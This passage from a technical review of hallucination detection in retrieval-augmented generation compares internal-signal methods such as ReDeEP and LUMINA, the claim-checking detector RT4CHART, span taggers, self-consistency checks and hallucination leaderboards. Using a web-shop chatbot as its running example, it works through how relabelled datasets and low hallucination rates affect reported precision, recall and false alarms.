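ReDeEP and LUMINA divide influence between the documents and the model's memory. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines another source of influence, the words the model has already written. Its method traces each fragment of an answer back through the network to the earlier text that contributed to it, and builds a graph with links from that text to the fragment. Hallucinated fragments tended to depend more on earlier fragments of the answer and less on the documents.

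A low context score doesn't by itself show that the model relied on memory. Suppose the chatbot has written "You have 21 days to return the laptop, and return postage is". The next word might be "free" because the model learned other shops' terms in training, or because a sentence that began with good news tends to continue that way. Both would show up as low context use. The graph can't distinguish them, because the method divides influence among pieces of text and assigns none to memory.

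On RAGTruth, Hu and colleagues report that the graph-based detector achieved F1 scores of 76.6% and 81.8% for the answers of two Llama models, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for the best earlier method. But the final decision comes from a version of AlignScore, the text-comparison model that FRANQ also uses. Its input is each fragment together with its main sources, so some of the success must come from comparing texts.

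Another graph method casts doubt on the idea that attention to the right evidence protects against errors. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, gave Llama-2-7B facts from a film database in the form of short triples, such as a title, "release year" and a date. They measured how strongly the model's attention concentrated on the facts that connect the question to the answer, and how closely its hidden states matched the supplied facts. These are the shares of wrong answers among 5,000 questions:

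| | Hidden states match the facts well | Hidden states match poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Attention concentrated on the key facts | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Attention more spread out | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Concentrated attention was associated with more errors when the match was good and fewer when it was poor. Because the relationship reverses, attention alone is a weak predictor of errors, and a detector that used only attention had an AUC of 0.55. Combining the two internal measures raised the AUC to 0.66. Adding surface features, such as the answer's length and number of commas, raised it to 0.83, and this gain was slightly more than half of the detector's total improvement over chance (0.5). The attention measure is also hard to use in practice because identifying the key facts requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

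### From memory use to hallucination

Yeh and colleagues spell out the reasoning that ReDeEP leaves partly implicit. A model that relies heavily on memory and hardly at all on the retrieved documents is more likely to hallucinate when the documents are relevant, correct and sufficient to answer the question, and the model's own knowledge is not enough. Sun and colleagues likewise restrict their method to accurate and relevant documents.

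The inference is sensible under those conditions, but many real questions don't meet them. The table applies it to answers the web shop's chatbot might give, assuming that the scores measure context use perfectly:

| Answer | Context use | Warning? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I couldn't find anything about delivery to Malta" | Low | Yes | Nothing |
| "EU law gives you at least 14 days", from memory | Low | Yes | Unsupported, but true |
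| "You have 21 days", which the model would have written anyway | Low | Possibly | Nothing |
| "You need the original box", taken from the outdated page | High | No | Supported, but false |
| "You have 21 days from the day you ordered", a misreading | High | No | Contradicts the page |

In the Malta case, where the documents are insufficient, a chatbot that declines to answer would say much the same with random pages in its input, so its context score is low. Yeh and colleagues found that many of LUMINA's false alarms on RAGTruth involved vague or irrelevant documents, where the model had either said it couldn't answer or filled in details from memory. GPT-5 classified a sample of 50 false alarms and attributed 24% to poor documents and another 32% to wrong labels.

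Low context use is no longer a bad sign when the task doesn't need documents, as with the 14-day rule. If the documents are wrong, the measure can even flag a model that corrects the outdated box rule from memory and give a reassuring score to one that repeats it.

The misreading is a problem even when every condition holds, because the answer is a hallucination despite high context use. LUMINA has a related weakness with summaries. Of 50 hallucinations that LUMINA missed, GPT-5 attributed 64% to generally low scores on summaries, where most of the text follows the source and makes the part that doesn't harder to detect.

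*RAGognizer* (2026) shows how much a detector can depend on having documents. Its detector, trained on answers with documents, reached an AUC of 0.94 when the context contradicted the model's memory, but 0.69 when there was no context. The other detectors tested also did much worse without documents.

### Whether the scores measure memory

Nearly all of this evidence compares the scores with labels that mark whether a claim is supported or correct. These labels don't record where the claim came from, so the comparison can show that a score detects hallucinations, but not that it measures reliance on memory.

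Sun and colleagues came closest to testing this by separating out what the model already knew. They had Llama-2-7B answer without documents and picked out the cases it got right. When it answered those truthfully with documents, its parametric scores were lower and its context scores higher than in hallucinated answers. They conclude that the model draws more on the documents and less on memory when it knows the answer.

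That is possible, but surprising for a score meant to measure memory, since memory could contribute most in these cases. The comparison also mixes two differences, because one group of answers was both known and truthful and the other was hallucinated. A fairer test would compare known truthful answers with truthful answers that the model could not have given alone.

Another interpretation fits the results at least as well, though these experiments didn't set out to test it. The scores may rise when the model settles on a word late or without much certainty. A familiar answer that the document confirms would then score low, because the model would settle on it early. A guess would score high even if the model had no relevant memory to draw on.

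In LUMINA's formula, greater uncertainty in the middle layers makes the denominator smaller and the internal score larger. When Yeh and colleagues tested the formula's two parts separately, the part based on uncertainty did better than the part based on lateness for all four models (0.716 and 0.702 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.765 for the two combined). *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces ReDeEP's scores with estimates of semantic entropy, which is uncertainty about the meaning of an answer, and reports accuracy 3% to 10% better than ReDeEP's. This improvement may mean that ReDeEP's "memory" score was already measuring something like uncertainty.

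The published example in *InterpDetect* supports the same conclusion. The model calculates a company's growth rate as −2161/10327 but reports −20.7% instead of −20.9%. This looks like an arithmetic mistake, and it is hard to see how a remembered fact could have displaced one from the document.

Memory may still play a role. If feed-forward layers do store facts, some of their late activity is presumably recall. Uncertainty alone also usually detected hallucinations less well than LUMINA did, although LUMINA's additional context score could account for the difference. The logit lens is a doubtful measuring tool too, and *FACTUM* (2026) calls it an unreliable proxy for the true state of the residual stream. Islam and colleagues' estimate of memory's share was nearly the same with and without hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that excess memory use distinguishes hallucinations.

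A better test would compare correct answers drawn from a document with correct answers drawn from memory. For the first group, researchers could ask about invented facts concerning fictional shops, which the model could only learn from the document. For the second, they could ask about well-known facts without providing a document. A memory score should be higher for the second group even when the model is equally confident in both. If the score tracks confidence instead, it may still be useful for detecting hallucinations, but it shouldn't be called a memory score.

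## What each definition requires a detector to catch

Internal scores, text comparisons and truth checks all go by the name of hallucination detection, but they look for different things. The table applies five definitions of hallucination to the chatbot's claims about the laptop:

| Claim | Contradicts the page | Unsupported by the page | False | Unsupported and false | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
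| You have 21 days to return it | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
| You have 30 days to return it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| EU law gives online buyers at least 14 days | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Return postage is free | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| You need the original box | No | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

The first four definitions give the same result only for the 21-day and 30-day claims. Most entries in the last column are unknown because a claim's wording doesn't show where it came from.

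The definitions also differ in what a detector needs and in what it will miss even if it works perfectly:

| A hallucination is a claim that... | The detector needs | It misses |
|---|---|---|
| contradicts the documents | The answer and the retrieved context | Invented additions, such as free postage |
| lacks support in the documents | The answer and the retrieved context | False claims that the documents support, such as the box rule |
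| is false | Reliable, current facts from outside | True claims that readers can't check in the documents |
| is unsupported and false | The retrieved context and outside facts | False claims that the documents support |
| comes from memory | The model's internal states, or a way to rerun it with altered documents | Misread or outdated documents |

Most detectors for retrieval-augmented generation look for unsupported claims, which requires only the answer and the retrieved documents. Detecting false claims is harder. For example, to establish that a shop's return postage isn't free, a detector needs the shop's current terms, which a web search may not find. FRANQ estimates truth from the model's memory, which would probably contain little about a small shop.

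A detector for claims that are both unsupported and false can check support first, then look up only the claims the documents don't support. This saves work, but the detector never looks up the outdated box rule, because a document supports it. ReDeEP and LUMINA, which try to measure how much a model relies on memory, belong in the table's last row.

### How RT4CHART checks an answer

Yu and colleagues built the detector RT4CHART to find unsupported claims and show the evidence for each verdict. The free-trial example from earlier shows how it works. Of the four sentences in the retrieved context, the first two limit the extension to the free-trial plan and to verified new users, the third gives the trial's length as 14 days, and the fourth allows one extension of seven days.

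RT4CHART first splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time. The language model that does the splitting receives only the answer, so the documents can't influence how it words the claims. It must also keep qualifiers such as dates, quantities and "not". The example answer yields five claims.

The detector then divides the context into overlapping chunks and asks a language model to compare each claim with each chunk. With two sentences per chunk and an overlap of one, the example has three chunks:

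| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Combined label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not in context | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not in context | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Not in context | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
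| Verified new users can extend it once by 7 days | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context | Not in context |

A fixed rule combines the chunk labels for each claim *i*:

$$\hat{y}_i = \begin{cases} \text{contradicted} & \text{if any chunk contradicts the claim} \\ \text{entailed} & \text{if none contradicts it and at least one entails it} \\ \text{not in context} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

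Next, the language model checks every claim again, this time against the full context. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the model receives that chunk as a hint about where to look, but it must still find the evidence in the full text. For claims labelled "not in context", it searches without a hint. No single chunk supported the claim about the seven-day extension, but the model finds support for it this way.

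Finally, RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or unsupported. Here three of the five claims fail, and the answer is labeled "contradicted" because a contradiction outranks missing support. RT4CHART also returns the sentences that support or contradict each claim, so a reviewer can check its labels.

The full-context check mostly makes RT4CHART flag more answers, whereas finding scattered support, as in the example, would make it flag fewer. The published figures imply that the number of flagged answers rose on both test collections when the check was added. On RAGTruth++, the check raised *recall*, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, from 0.655 to 0.718. *Precision*, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, fell slightly from 0.851 to 0.845.

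Because one rejected claim is enough to flag an answer, the checker's mistakes also add up in long answers. If it wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, it would flag 33% of faithful answers with twenty claims. Chunk size can also affect precision. Yu and colleagues normally used chunks of 25 sentences with an overlap of 10. When they cut the chunks to 15 sentences, precision fell from 0.772 to 0.636, perhaps because smaller chunks more often leave out a sentence that changes a claim's meaning.

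### Other kinds of detector

#### Span taggers

A span tagger marks the words in an answer that look hallucinated, without first splitting the answer into claims. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes a small span tagger trained on RAGTruth. It reads the documents, the question and the answer as one text and gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a span. The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers per second on a single GPU, so it could run on every reply from a busy chatbot. But it doesn't identify the passage that a flagged span contradicts, and it was trained to treat contradicted and unverifiable text alike.

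#### Whole-answer scorers

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, offers a model that scores an entire answer from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 means "hallucinated". The answer in the free-trial example scored 0.32, so the model classified it correctly, but the score doesn't identify the hallucinated claims. One invented detail in a long, otherwise faithful answer may not lower the score below 0.5.

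#### Self-consistency checks

SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several times. A claim that appears in one answer but not in the others may be a hallucination, because made-up claims tend to change from one answer to the next. Yu and colleagues sampled ten alternative answers and had a language model judge whether each one supported the original.

Self-consistency is a poor substitute for comparing the answer with the documents. If the chatbot learned from other shops that returns take 30 days, it may repeat this in all ten answers, making the error look reliable. The check can also flag a faithful detail that the other answers leave out.

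### How the labels change the results

Yu and colleagues compared these detectors on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth. RAGTruth++ comes from an outside company, while they made RAGTruth-Enhance themselves.

| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision | Recall | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.920 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
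| Vectara's scorer | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.894 | 0.608 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.167 |

On RAGTruth's original labels, Kovács and Recski measured LettuceDetect's precision at 0.804 and its recall at 0.781. On the new labels, its precision is higher, but it misses many more of the marked hallucinations. We would expect this from a detector trained on labels that left out many errors, because it learned to leave unmarked some of the errors that the original annotators had left unmarked.

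RT4CHART had higher recall on its developers' own labels, in RAGTruth-Enhance, than on the outside labels in RAGTruth++. Part of the difference comes from restaurant overviews, which only RAGTruth-Enhance includes and where RT4CHART's recall was 0.983. But its recall was also higher on the two tasks that both datasets include, at 0.892 on answers to questions and 0.829 on summaries, compared with 0.718 for the two together on RAGTruth++. The developers' dataset may favour their detector, since a language model chose which of the original labels they reviewed. RAGTruth++ is the fairer test for that reason, and RT4CHART still had by far the best recall there.

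RT4CHART's full procedure accounts for only a small part of that lead. Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, the language model inside RT4CHART, a single prompt to find the hallucinated spans. On RAGTruth++, it reached a precision of 0.861, a recall of 0.630 and an F1 of 0.727. The full procedure had an F1 of 0.776, and Vectara's scorer, the best of the other detectors, had 0.424. Splitting and checking claims helped much more with locating errors exactly, where RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.404 and the single prompt had 0.081.

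The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yu and colleagues adapted it to judge support by the documents and chose the cutoff for a warning. A version using GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.719 and a precision of 0.497 on RAGTruth's original labels, so SelfCheckGPT's low recall in this comparison may be largely due to the setup.

When most answers contain hallucinations, a detector can get a high F1 even if it flags many faithful answers. By the earlier estimate, about 62% of the answers in RAGTruth-Enhance contain a hallucination. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.77, higher than LettuceDetect (0.681) or Vectara's scorer (0.724). RT4CHART scored higher, at 0.845, but by the same estimate it flagged about 42% of the faithful answers, compared with 9% for LettuceDetect.

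Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, raised RT4CHART's recall on RAGTruth-Enhance to 0.992 but lowered its precision to 0.663. With GLM-4.7, it flagged roughly four in five faithful answers. On RAGTruth++, the same change raised F1 from 0.776 to 0.887. The stronger model may have found real errors that the RAGTruth-Enhance labels still miss, or it may be too strict. These scores can't be used to tell which, because they are calculated as if the labels were correct.

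### Why contradictions are harder to detect

A detector with good overall recall can still miss most contradictions. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) presents a new span detector whose recall was 75.8% for evident baseless text and 82.9% for subtle baseless text, but only 15.8% for evident conflicts and 18.3% for subtle conflicts.

The detector works by hiding part of an answer and searching the source for something that fits the gap. In training, Yamada and Arase replaced a phrase *s* with two placeholders, one for its start and one for its end, and scored how well a stretch of the source from token *i* to token *j* matched them:

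$$c(s, i, j) = \text{sim}(\mathbf{m}_s, \mathbf{d}_i) + \text{sim}(\mathbf{m}_e, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here **m**ₛ and **m**ₑ are the model's internal representations of the two placeholders, **d**ᵢ and **d**ⱼ are those of the source tokens, and sim is cosine similarity. Training pushed the best match's score above 1.4 for faithful phrases and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. In use, the detector hides one token at a time and flags that token if its best match scores below 0.68.

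This works for additions, because nothing in the source resembles them. If the chatbot offers free postage, the help page has no text about postage to match. But a contradiction concerns something the source does discuss, so the detector can usually find a good match. In an example from Yamada and Arase, a pharmacists' association opposes laws that require or prohibit its members' participation in lethal injections. A model wrote that the association had "urged" laws prohibiting participation. The detector matched "urged" to "oppose" with a score of 0.787 and did not flag the error, although the two words have nearly opposite meanings.

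A more basic weakness of the method is that the detector hides each word it checks, so the word can't affect its own score. If "21" and "30" are single tokens, the gap in "You have ... days to return the laptop" gets the same score whichever number the chatbot wrote. The detector can catch the wrong number only if the words around it also look out of place. That may have happened in another example, where an answer applied a law to employers with "twenty or more employees" and the source gave "four to fifteen". The word "twenty" scored 0.471, low enough for a warning.

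A detector can have high overall recall despite this failure when contradictions are rare. In Yamada and Arase's question-answering test data, contradictions made up only 7.5% of the hallucinated text. The detector missed 86% of the contradictions but still had an overall recall of 82.7%, the highest of the four methods compared. In summaries, where contradictions were about a third of the hallucinated text, its overall recall was 38.0%.

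Comparing text by similarity can also miss additions if the answer closely imitates its source. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) counted a sentence in an answer as supported if it was similar enough to a retrieved passage. Llama 2's hallucinated answers scored slightly lower than its faithful ones, as they should, but GPT-4's hallucinated answers scored higher than its faithful ones. One of them, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got a perfect score because its wording followed the passages so closely. The reversal for GPT-4 is weak evidence, since its test answers probably included only about six hallucinations, but the keyboard example suggests that better writing can make an error harder to detect.

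A language model that compares a claim with the documents can detect that 30 isn't 21, but contradictions remain difficult. RT4CHART recognized only 40.9% of the answers that annotators had labelled as containing a contradiction in RAGTruth-Enhance, and 62.9% of its contradiction labels were correct. It may have flagged many of the answers it missed as unsupported, which would be enough for a shop that blocks every unsupported claim. A shop that tolerates harmless additions but wants to stop contradictions would need to test separately how well the detector distinguishes the two.

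### What leaderboards count as a failure

Two well-known leaderboards rank models by how well they keep to a document. Both test for unsupported claims, so by their rules the claim about EU law should fail and the outdated box rule should pass. The two leaderboards' failure rates still aren't comparable.

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. The answer fails if it contains even one informative claim that neither the document nor the user's request supports, unless that kind of claim needs no support. It also fails if it doesn't properly address the request, because otherwise a model could score well with vague answers. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer, and the benchmark averages their results.

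*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reported pass rates of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Developers have released stronger models since.

The judges themselves make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers that people had also rated, and the published percentages imply these counts:

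| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged ungrounded | 75 | 115 |
| Of these, ungrounded according to people | 33 | 46 |
| Ungrounded answers missed, of 68 | 35 | 22 |

So the human raters accepted most of the answers that each judge rejected. They considered 79% of the 320 answers grounded, while the two judges' average would be 70%. The human raters may have missed errors too, as RAGTruth's annotators did. The ranking can still be informative if the judges make similar mistakes with every model, but a score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of a model's answers contain hallucinations.

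Vectara's leaderboard tests only summaries. Models must summarize more than 7,700 articles, each in at most a fifth of its length, using only the article's text and without inferring anything. A summary fails if Vectara's own detector scores it below 0.5. Refusals don't count as failures, so a model could lower its failure rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its list of the best 25 models includes only those that summarized at least 95%.

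When Vectara launched the current version, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for harder articles and for longer ones.

Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard. Differences in documents and tasks explain some of the gap, as do differences in scoring rules. FACTS Grounding fails an answer for a single unsupported claim or for being unhelpful, while Vectara's scorer gives one overall verdict and doesn't penalize unhelpfulness. That scorer also missed 39% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth-Enhance and 73% in RAGTruth++. If it misses as many on the leaderboard, the true rates could be considerably higher, though false alarms would inflate the reported rates.

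FaithJudge, the subject of the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), shows a language model several summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations, then asks it to judge a new summary. The model agreed with human labels much more closely with these examples than without them. The method suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, but the web shop can't have people label several answers to every question before a customer asks it.

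### When most warnings are false alarms

A detector's precision depends on how common hallucinations are as well as on how good the detector is. Let π be the share of answers that contain a hallucination, *r* the detector's recall and *f* the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

When π is small, even a low *f* applies to so many faithful answers that the false alarms outnumber the correct warnings.

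Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, report a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on RAGTruth for a small detector that checks individual claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinations that a detector catches and the share of faithful text that it passes. Suppose another detector manages 84% on both counts for whole answers, so that *r* = 0.84 and *f* = 0.16. By Shen's count of RAGTruth's original labels, GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its answers to questions and Llama-2-7B in 51.2%. The same detector would then produce very different results for the two models:

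| Per 1,000 answers | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 44 | 512 |
| Of these, flagged | 37 | 430 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 153 | 78 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 19% | 85% |

About four in five warnings about GPT-4's answers are false alarms. For half the warnings to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most 3.9% of faithful answers. The original annotators missed many errors, so GPT-4's real hallucination rate was probably higher than 4.4%, but even at twice that rate, only 34% of the warnings would be correct. As models hallucinate less, a larger share of warnings will be false alarms unless the detector improves.

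A language model used as a judge shows a similar pattern. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether RAGTruth's answers contained hallucinations. Its recall was above 93% for all three tasks. Its precision was 76.6% for restaurant overviews, where hallucinations are common, but 38.0% for summaries and 30.1% for answers to questions. These figures use the original labels, so some apparent false alarms were probably real hallucinations that nobody had marked.

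Vukovic and colleagues reduced the false alarms by having the model turn the documents into a database and query it before deciding. In one case, an answer stated that the passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The database contained a typical price of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the model flagged the answer as a contradiction. On question answering, precision rose from 30.1% to 42.8%, while recall fell from 97.5% to 92.5%. But the database can also introduce errors. When the researchers checked 50 documents from this task, the database had captured all the information in only 80% of them.

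Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a warning. In the GPT-4 example, a reviewer could read the 190 flagged answers instead of all 1,000 and still find 37 of the 44 hallucinations. If the shop's software blocked every flagged answer, it would withhold 153 faithful answers to stop those 37 hallucinations. That could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but is unlikely to be for questions about returning a laptop.
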